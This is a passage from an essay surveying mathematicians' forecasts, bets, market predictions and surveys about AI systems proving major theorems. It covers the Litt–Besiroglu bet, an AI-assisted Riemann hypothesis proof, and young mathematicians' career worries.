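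These people disagree about what mathematicians should want, so they could still all agree on what AI will be able to do in 2030. Someone who shares Thurston's values can accept a short timeline and regret it. *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (Ng, 2026) illustrates the difference between the two questions. Ng, a doctoral student in Bonn, proposes to redefine a mathematician as somebody who strives to understand human understanding of mathematics. This definition would not make an AI system any less capable, since a system could settle every famous conjecture without meeting it.

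The objection does affect the timeline if AI systems can't explain what they prove, since the best mathematicians can. The evidence is mixed. In First Proof's October round, the systems' writing had improved less than their correctness. But Vakil and his colleagues found an AI proof of a simple case so clear that it showed them how the general argument should go. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), who teaches in Paris, describes using models to explain unfamiliar mathematics, among many other tasks. He still supervises them closely, giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically himself.

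Training a model to explain is harder than training it to prove, because no program can check an explanation the way Lean checks a proof. It may still be possible, by giving the model's explanations to readers, human or machine, and measuring how much better they then do on a related problem they haven't seen. The colouring argument would score far higher on such a test than a log of Stickel's search.

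Another worry about ability is that AI progress may itself depend on people simplifying mathematics. Tao notes that models learn from theories that people have spent centuries simplifying. Avigad argues that concepts and symbols have always been central to efficient reasoning and will stay so. For example, multiplying two 20-digit numbers by repeated addition can take nearly 10²⁰ additions, while the column method taught in school needs only 400 products of single digits. The better method saves work for computers as well as people. If AI systems produce long proofs without finding better concepts, each new result could take more work than the last.

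So far there is little sign of this. OpenAI's agents built their Navier–Stokes proof on an Euler proof that was only days old and that nobody had had time to simplify. Gowers's own group in Cambridge had tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people find proofs, and he concedes that language models now do it without those insights. Both examples suggest that systems can make a lot of progress without people first digesting the mathematics, at least while most of what they build on is old and well organised. They provide much less evidence about a theory in which machines produced several layers in a row and nobody tidied any of them.

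### Avigad's wider view

Avigad thinks mathematicians concede too much when they leave the proofs to AI and look for "a meaningful residue" for themselves. Companies have spent billions of dollars teaching language models to prove theorems, which by his estimate is orders of magnitude more than anyone has spent on other uses of AI in mathematics. Some of those other uses, such as finding patterns in data, give people something new to understand instead of a finished answer, as happened with the discovery of murmurations of elliptic curves.

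He also expects ideas of good mathematics to change, as they have before. In 1964 the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel wrote that Serge Lang's abstract style had disfigured his results. Siegel compared Lang to a pig in a beautiful garden and feared that mathematics would perish before the end of the century. That abstract style is now standard, partly because it solved classical problems. A proof that looks unintelligible to one generation may therefore be normal to the next. But Siegel's opponents understood their methods and could teach them, while nobody can yet understand or teach the Riemann proof.

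The danger Avigad takes most seriously is that scientists and engineers will stop using mathematics to understand their work and simply ask an AI system. Mathematics would then lose much of its importance, however well mathematicians understood it among themselves. He wants mathematicians to help build the new tools, which few of them can do now. He says young people who learned these skills often had to leave mathematics because their publications didn't count when they applied for jobs.

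### Long proofs by people

For decades, mathematicians have had proofs that no one person could check, such as Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. Nguyen's example is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Its proof is spread over thousands of pages by many authors. Experts announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but one large part was missing until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in more than 1,000 pages. Other mathematicians used the classification throughout those two decades.

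These cases are strong evidence that mathematics can use a proof that doesn't fit in one person's head, but they don't fully answer Tao. For each part of the classification, some living person had written the argument and could explain it. In early December, large parts of the Riemann proof had no such person. Mathematicians can ask Claude questions, as they can't with a dead author, but somebody then has to judge whether the answers are right.

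The comparison also counts against the long human proofs. Mathematicians have spent decades on a shorter, better organised proof of the classification of finite simple groups because they regard the original as unsatisfactory. Most would say that the theorem is known but the work on it is unfinished. The same seems a fair description of the Riemann hypothesis if it were proved in a way nobody understood.

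### How quickly people have absorbed AI proofs

Nobody seems to have systematically measured how many AI proofs other mathematicians read or reuse. The dates of the best-known results give a rough idea.

| Result | Check | Explanation that people could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances (May) | Mathematicians checked it before the announcement | A simplified proof of a few pages from nine outside experts |
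| Jacobian conjecture (19 July) | By the next day | Four days later |
| Navier–Stokes with a force (8 September) | Lean version at the announcement | Hardly anyone could follow the paper that month |
| OpenAI's manuscripts (6 October) | About half unverified at release | Mathematicians were still complaining about unreadable papers on 29 October |
| Riemann hypothesis (20 November) | The next day, for the classical version | Nobody understood it fully in early December |

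The Jacobian map fits on three lines and the Riemann proof has 17 million lines of code, but each took a day or less to check. Mathematicians understood the Jacobian result within days and were much slower to understand the long proofs. This comparison is a little unfair because the Riemann proof had been public for only about two weeks.

Famous results also attract unusually good readers. Few proofs will have nine leading mathematicians competing to simplify them. The unchecked AI proofs on the Erdős problems site are mostly far shorter than the Navier–Stokes paper, so length can't be the only reason they remain unchecked. Experts have limited time and may not think a minor problem is worth an afternoon.

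AI systems have also begun to help people digest proofs. When Anthropic's Mythos helped find a simpler unit distance construction, people already understood the original proof and knew what a simpler one should look like. With the Riemann proof, a system would have to find the short explanation, if there is one, before anyone knew what to ask for.

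## What mathematicians predicted and how they are divided now

Tao warned about a major proof that nobody could explain, and his warning came true within months, when Alpöge released the Riemann proof. Most forecasts about AI and mathematics are harder to score, because many have no date and others depend on words such as "research" or "superhuman" that readers can interpret differently.

### Forecasts before 2025

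In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. No computer had done so by 1968. The first plausible candidate is the 1996 computer proof of the Robbins conjecture, which came about 28 years after their deadline.

Gowers allowed far more time. In 2000 he imagined a golden age in which computers would do "the boring bits" while mathematicians worked on deeper ideas. He thought it was "unlikely to last for long", because during the next century computers would become good enough at proving theorems to revolutionise pure research completely. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that a team at Carnegie Mellon University declared in April 2026 that the golden age was starting. The team had just used SAT solvers, code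 from language models and formal verification to solve a problem in Ramsey theory, the subject of Erdős's coin-tossing proof. The unit distance disproof followed a month later. Gowers was right about the direction, but he deserves little credit for the timing because his forecast covered a hundred years.

Around the time it launched FrontierMath in 2024, Epoch AI interviewed three Fields medallists (Tao, Gowers and Richard Borcherds) and Evan Chen, an expert on the Mathematical Olympiad. All four thought that AI could in principle automate mathematical research. Gowers expected it to take over techniques that are "at some fundamental level routine, but for most people not routine", because most people lack the right expertise. Litt described the models of February 2026 in nearly the same terms, so this forecast came true in little more than a year.

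Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at research in "about ten years or so", which means around 2034, but he was confident only that it would take more than one year and less than a hundred. Strong chess players had once told him that computers would never understand certain things about chess, and he gave little weight to mathematicians who said the same about their subject.

Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years, a period that ends in 2028. "I don't see that happening," he said, because mathematicians would first need long experience of working alongside it. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture may already have proved him wrong, since the model apparently had no mathematical help. But people gave it the problem, so his forecast has held so far if research includes choosing the question.

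He was too cautious about formal proofs. He expected that in about five years a mathematician would be able to explain a proof to a program that would help formalise it, but Claude formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem after about two years.

Chen's optimism about conjectures has held up worst so far. He thought language models would be "really, really good" at making them because they can compare distant fields systematically, whereas people rely on chance connections made at conferences. Two years later, Yang-Hui He could not name a major AI conjecture that had passed the Birch Test. Chen set no deadline, so his forecast has not failed, but models have improved much more slowly at making conjectures than at the proofs that he and the others expected to be difficult.

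Christian Szegedy, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of the AI company xAI, was bolder than any of the four. He set 2026 as his target for a superhuman AI mathematician, but "superhuman" is too loose a word for anyone to score the forecast. Several results of 2026 qualify if it means proving theorems that the best mathematicians could not, but by early December nobody had shown a system that was better than them at every part of research.

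### Litt's bet

Litt's forecasts are the most useful record, because he made them often, put money on one and explained why he changed his mind. In March 2025 he posted a social media thread mocking inflated claims about AI. In the discussion that followed, Tamay Besiroglu offered him a bet. Besiroglu had led work on FrontierMath and later co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, so he had a business interest in the subject.

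*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025), a page on the prediction market Manifold, gives the terms of Besiroglu's bet. Besiroglu would win if, by March 2030, the best AI models could write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics* published in 2025, without detailed mathematical guidance and with at most $100,000 of computation per paper. Litt would be the judge.

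Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* gives the stakes as $250 from Besiroglu against three times as much from Litt. If *p* is the chance that AI succeeds, Litt's expected profit in dollars was

250(1 − *p*) − 750*p* = 250 − 1,000*p*

which is positive only if *p* is below 25%. He wrote at the time that AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by 2030 but was "quite unlikely" to produce one on its own.

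Four months later, after the Olympiad results, Litt asked in a post whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The proof arrived 16 months after that. His remark was not strictly false, since he had denied only that anyone could see the proof coming and Alpöge chose the approach, but anyone who planned by it would still have been badly surprised.

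In January 2026 he put the models at "about the level of a contest problem" (Alberto, *The Month AI Conquered Math*, 2026). The following month he said he now expected to lose the bet (Marginal Revolution, *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). In March he told a radio programme that AI would probably do high-quality research autonomously within five or six years, but that people working with AI would do even better research (The World, *AI is rapidly changing math, and mathematicians are defining their role*, 2026).

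He conceded in early August, less than 17 months into a five-year bet, after OpenAI announced its ten advances. But he told Be Giant that what he had bet against "still has not happened" and that he expected it very soon. His concession is therefore another forecast, and a fairly credible one, since it cost him $750 and he had been known as a sceptic.

Litt acknowledged that progress was faster and more uneven than he had expected. He had imagined that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but the models' best work covers "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". In 2025 he thought the models lacked some abilities that a person with all their knowledge would have. Some of these turned out to be easy to add, and others were unnecessary because the models are so far ahead of people in other respects. This fits the view that many AI results are shallow generalisations.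 It also suggests that listing the human abilities a model lacks may reveal little about which theorems it can prove.

The uneven progress makes the bet hard to judge. In 2025, Litt wrote on the market page that he wasn't sure how to decide the bet if models could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others, though he would lean towards giving Besiroglu the win. He also said that the ability had to be repeatable, but that an AI autonomously proving the Riemann hypothesis "or something" would probably be enough.

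The autumn results came close to meeting the bet's terms but did not clearly meet them. The Riemann proof does not count as autonomous because Alpöge contributed to it. OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is number theory and might be good enough, but it is unclear how much human help or computation it took. The bet's cost limit is strict. At public prices, the computation for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof cost about 65 times that limit.

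By September Litt was asking his colleagues to plan for systems "robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics". *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) takes as a premise that such systems will exist soon, and Litt expects the recent trend to last at least another year. In August he had spoken at a meeting on the future of mathematics hosted by OpenAI. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) explains that the participants took superhuman AI as a starting point and agreed not to debate it. The meeting is therefore not evidence that the mathematicians there expected superhuman AI soon.

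### Markets and forecasting sites

Larger groups have also made forecasts. Metaculus users submitted estimates for *When will a computer program be listed as an author*. Manifold users trade with play money in markets such as *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* and *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems*. Solflare's market *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* does not mention AI.

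| Date of forecast | Question | Forecast | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | When will the *Annals* list a program as an author? (Metaculus) | median May 2030 | open |
| January 2025 | When will a journal publish an independent AI solution of a Millennium problem? (Metaculus) | median March 2034 | open; the Navier–Stokes theorem is a candidate |
| April 2026 | Will AI meet the terms of Litt's bet by March 2030? (Manifold) | 63% | open, though Litt has conceded |
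| April 2026 | Will AI settle one of 129 listed conjectures before 2027? (Manifold) | 29% | depends on how much human help is allowed |
| April 2026 | Will AI be better than any person at proving theorems by the end of 2030? (Manifold) | 18% | open |
| June 2026 | Will the Clay Institute award another Millennium Prize before 2030? (Solflare) | 38% | open |

Several of these questions measure how institutions behave. A journal can refuse to list a program as an author however good the program's work is. The Clay Institute's waiting period means a correct proof from November 2026 may not win a prize before 2029. International Business Times reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that the rules come from "a pre-AI era".

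The groups were also small. Metaculus had 29 forecasters on the first question. The markets on the 129 conjectures and on beating every human had 24 and 12 traders, compared with 293 for Litt's bet. The estimates of 63% and 18% are compatible because they concern different questions. A system could write excellent papers in some areas and still lose to specialists on a typical conjecture, which is roughly how Litt described the models in August.

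Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of AI, publicly disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, according to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate, but both had thought the result unlikely.

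Yudkowsky wrote after Alpöge's announcement that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035" a week earlier. If he reported the date correctly, they were nine years too late, but he did not say which forecasters he meant. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* and also reports that most people had not expected the result at all.

Nearly all the recent forecasts that can already be judged were too slow. This is partly unavoidable, because by December 2026 a forecast for 2034 can have been proved too slow but not yet too fast. It will take years to learn whether forecasters such as Tsimerman and now Litt were too optimistic.

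In March 2026 Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians were fairly sure that for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "a new type of mathematics has to be created", or else a new connection between separate fields (Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He said this eight months before the proof, so he could not have fitted the standard to the result. If specialists find that Alpöge and Claude's proof contains neither, then either mathematicians had overestimated the problem's difficulty or a very long argument can replace a new idea.

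### Surveys and interviews

Nobody seems to have polled a representative sample of mathematicians about AI. The published surveys and interviews cover people who were easy to reach or who chose to answer. These sources are good evidence that an opinion exists but don't reliably show how common it is.

*The Social Proof* (December 2025) is based on a year of interviews with 30 mathematicians, from doctoral students to emeritus professors. The interviewer tried to avoid leading questions by asking about particular events, such as how they had started on their latest problem or when they had last thought a machine should do some tedious task. The mathematicians were using AI to search the literature, write code, typeset formulas, and sometimes prove small lemmas. Thomas Bitoun, who works in Shanghai, had used Google's Gemini to find a reference that experts could not give him, but the same answer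 included another reference that didn't exist.

The questionnaire had no question about AI's future capabilities, but the interviewer concluded that the near future would bring tools for search and understanding, not an "ultimate prover". Five months later, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. The forecast was wrong, though the account of everyday use may have remained accurate for most mathematicians.

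*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an Understanding AI article, draws on a reporter's conversations with more than 20 people at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July 2026, from new Fields medallists to students about to start graduate school. To the reporter's surprise, many were optimistic about how AI would affect their own work, at least in the near term. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, pays $200 a month for an AI system that searches papers, fills gaps in proofs and reviews his drafts. He decides on the project and its methods first, and wants the AI to work on his ideas. The article gives no count of how many people were optimistic, and people who attend a large congress are not typical of mathematicians. The conversations took place before OpenAI's ten advances and the autumn announcements.

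*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) is the largest survey, and its responses were the most pessimistic. It reports answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. The three researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), kept an online form open from 17 September to 8 October and asked colleagues elsewhere to pass it on. The form also spread through group chats.

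In The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*, 69.9% of the 266 people who answered one question said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the last couple of months, and about 9% said they had become more likely to. Worried people may have been keener to answer. If they were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 54%, and it would fall below half only if they were more than 2.3 times as likely. The survey is therefore fairly strong evidence that many young mathematicians are reconsidering their careers, though the exact percentage is uncertain. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% would also have given the same answer as someone who had decided to leave.

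Brandenberger and colleagues say that the survey was not rigorous and that their own views may have influenced the questions. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. They published a random half of the written comments they had permission to quote, which is a better guide to respondents' views than the most striking ones would be.

Several of these comments describe changes in how people work. One respondent no longer talks freely about unfinished projects. Another says authors can no longer list open problems at the end of a paper, because somebody will give them to a model. Gowers took the sumset questions for his experiment from a paper that listed open problems, so AI may be reducing the supply of questions that both mathematicians and AI systems use. A third respondent finds it harder to justify building theory in small steps when an AI system has already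 solved the problem meant to test the theory.

Mark Hagen of the University of Bristol opened another questionnaire on 24 October. In *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, Hagen (2026) asks for written answers and makes them public. He includes questions about people's jobs and finances to see how these affect opinion. He says the questionnaire isn't a rigorous survey.

### What AI can do now

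A mathematician who calls the excitement about AI exaggerated may mean that the systems are weak, that they will stop improving, that proving theorems isn't the point of mathematics, or that AI is bad for the field. Mathematicians who agree on one of these claims often disagree on the others.

Mathematicians disagree least about what AI can do now. The 25 Fields medallists who signed the September letter accept that language models can solve major problems, and Klainerman accepts many of the proofs. Abhishek Saha wrote that in his area the best models are "at least as good as a solid and indefatigable PhD student". He spent one day with GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would once have taken weeks. Gowers says GPT-5.6 Pro has twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had already spent considerable time on. He found this "very strange and not particularly pleasant", according to The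 Decoder.

A few people still disagree. One respondent to the MIT survey called AI "deeply incompetent at original research" and thought that mathematicians who credit it were playing down their own contributions. Another tested a model on one lemma. The model was right that the lemma was true, but it failed to produce a reference for its claim that the lemma was well known, and its proof was faulty.

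These reports don't have to conflict. In First Proof's October round, the best system solved nine problems while every answer from another system had major errors, so two mathematicians using different systems can have opposite experiences in the same month. Money also matters, as 62% of the 181 respondents who said how they pay for an AI subscription paid at least partly themselves.

The MIT form had no question about how capable people thought AI was, and one respondent complained about this. The responses therefore can't show whether the young mathematicians who are thinking of leaving expect AI to outdo them or only expect universities to act as though it will.

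### How soon it will do more

Tsimerman has taken the strongest position. The day after he received his Fields Medal, he told Understanding AI that "very shortly AI will become robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". He had just announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, and the job gives him a financial tie to a company that benefits when people believe such forecasts. But he was using the publicity to steer people towards work on AI safety, and his forecast is bad news for his own profession. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that he was questioning his own future in mathematics.

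He argues that skeptics replace each failed prediction with a new one. They first said that a machine that could talk would never do mathematics, and then that one that could solve contest problems would never do research. He expects the claim that AI can't build theories to fail in the same way. This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims of "never", but a weaker reason to expect success by a particular year. Simon and Newell's prediction also came true eventually, but not within the ten years they gave.

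Greg Burnham, who works on benchmarks at Epoch AI, agrees that mathematicians often comment on current models without considering the trend. But he thinks the evidence was consistent both with AI reaching a ceiling at new ideas and with it continuing to improve past that point. He said this before the autumn's results, which make a low ceiling less likely but don't rule out a ceiling at theory building.

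Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress, said he was "on the more optimistic side" about the future of mathematicians. He expects them to provide new theories and frameworks while AI fills in technical details. As AI gets stronger, he said, "we'll redefine what are technical details". Jordan Ellenberg similarly predicted in a 2014 book that if machines took over much of what counts as research, mathematicians would reclassify it as "computation".

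This has happened before, as with long multiplication and computer algebra. But Deng's view is almost impossible to refute as a forecast, because if mathematicians call whatever AI can do a technical detail, they will always be left with the rest, however little that is. His view becomes testable only if he says which theories people will still be building in, say, 2030.

Among the mathematicians named here, Klainerman most clearly rejects a short timeline. Yang-Hui He, Hadari and Koberda are nearer the middle, because none of them thinks theory building is beyond AI in principle. Bessis expects the old way of doing mathematics to disappear but thinks something will replace it, because people will still want to understand.

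### Whether proving theorems is research

Reactions to the Riemann proof show that this question is separate from the first two. The day after the announcement, when reporters still called the claim unverified, James Maynard put the chance that it was correct at 98% to 99%. He warned that checkers still had to confirm that the code proved the intended statement, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). Lean's developers soon confirmed that it did. Maynard later said that he was "super excited" about the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. His dissatisfaction concerned what he wants from a proof, since he had no doubts about what the system could do.

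Brian Conrad, a number theorist, criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand. Conrad had supervised the doctorate of Alessandro Masullo, who released an unfinished proof on the same day, after almost 12 years of work without AI. Conrad thought Masullo's draft was credible, but Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University, by contrast, called Alpöge and Claude's proof the pinnacle of mathematical research and credited Alpöge with guiding it.

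Conrad's criticism is close to Tao's standard that a proof is incomplete if no person can explain it. Someone who accepts this standard has a reason to deny that AI has done the whole job, but could still make any forecast about what AI will prove.

Litt also values understanding but is more optimistic. He imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can find and explain any of them. A mathematician there would immediately start asking questions and keep working until she understood the answers. One respondent to the MIT survey said much the same about new results, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Other respondents said they need to struggle with a problem before an idea feels like their own.

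### Whether mathematicians welcome it

Martin Hairer, Hugo Duminil-Copin and Deng signed the medallists' letter, which is evidence that they object to how companies use and announce AI results, but not that they oppose AI or reject a short timeline. Hairer also belongs to the independent group advising OpenAI, as does Gowers, who refused to sign. Duminil-Copin had told the interviewer for *The Social Proof* that he would value AI tools that rewrite a proof in another style, with more or less detail. Deng signed two months after calling himself an optimist.

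Kevin Buzzard's complaint at the Royal Society was also about the companies' conduct, and it does not imply a limit on what later models will do. Saha welcomes the tools and compares himself to a conductor who no longer has to play every instrument. He expects some academics to resist to the end, like John Henry, the folk hero who worked himself to death racing a steam drill.

The Leiden Declaration is evidence of concern among organised mathematicians. It grew out of a conference in September 2025, before any of the major AI results, and lists values its drafters want to preserve and a threat to each. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it as an organisation, but nobody knows how many individual mathematicians agree with it. Thousands of people signed the medallists' letter, but there was similarly no way to count those who disagreed.

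Age and job security divide people more clearly than any of these documents does. Avigad told Understanding AI that younger mathematicians are generally more anxious because they are less established. One respondent to the MIT survey fears that talk of a future spent digesting AI proofs is "mostly led by people who already have tenure", and doubts that anyone will pay for that work on a large scale. Another compares $2,000 of AI use for a professor with a postdoc who costs $40,000 a year, and doubts that administrators will choose the postdoc.

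Their worry doesn't depend on whether AI can replace a mathematician. Two people at the congress pointed to a White House report that argued for moving money away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. If governments and universities act on a forecast that AI will soon replace mathematicians, they could cut the posts in which people learn to do research, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.
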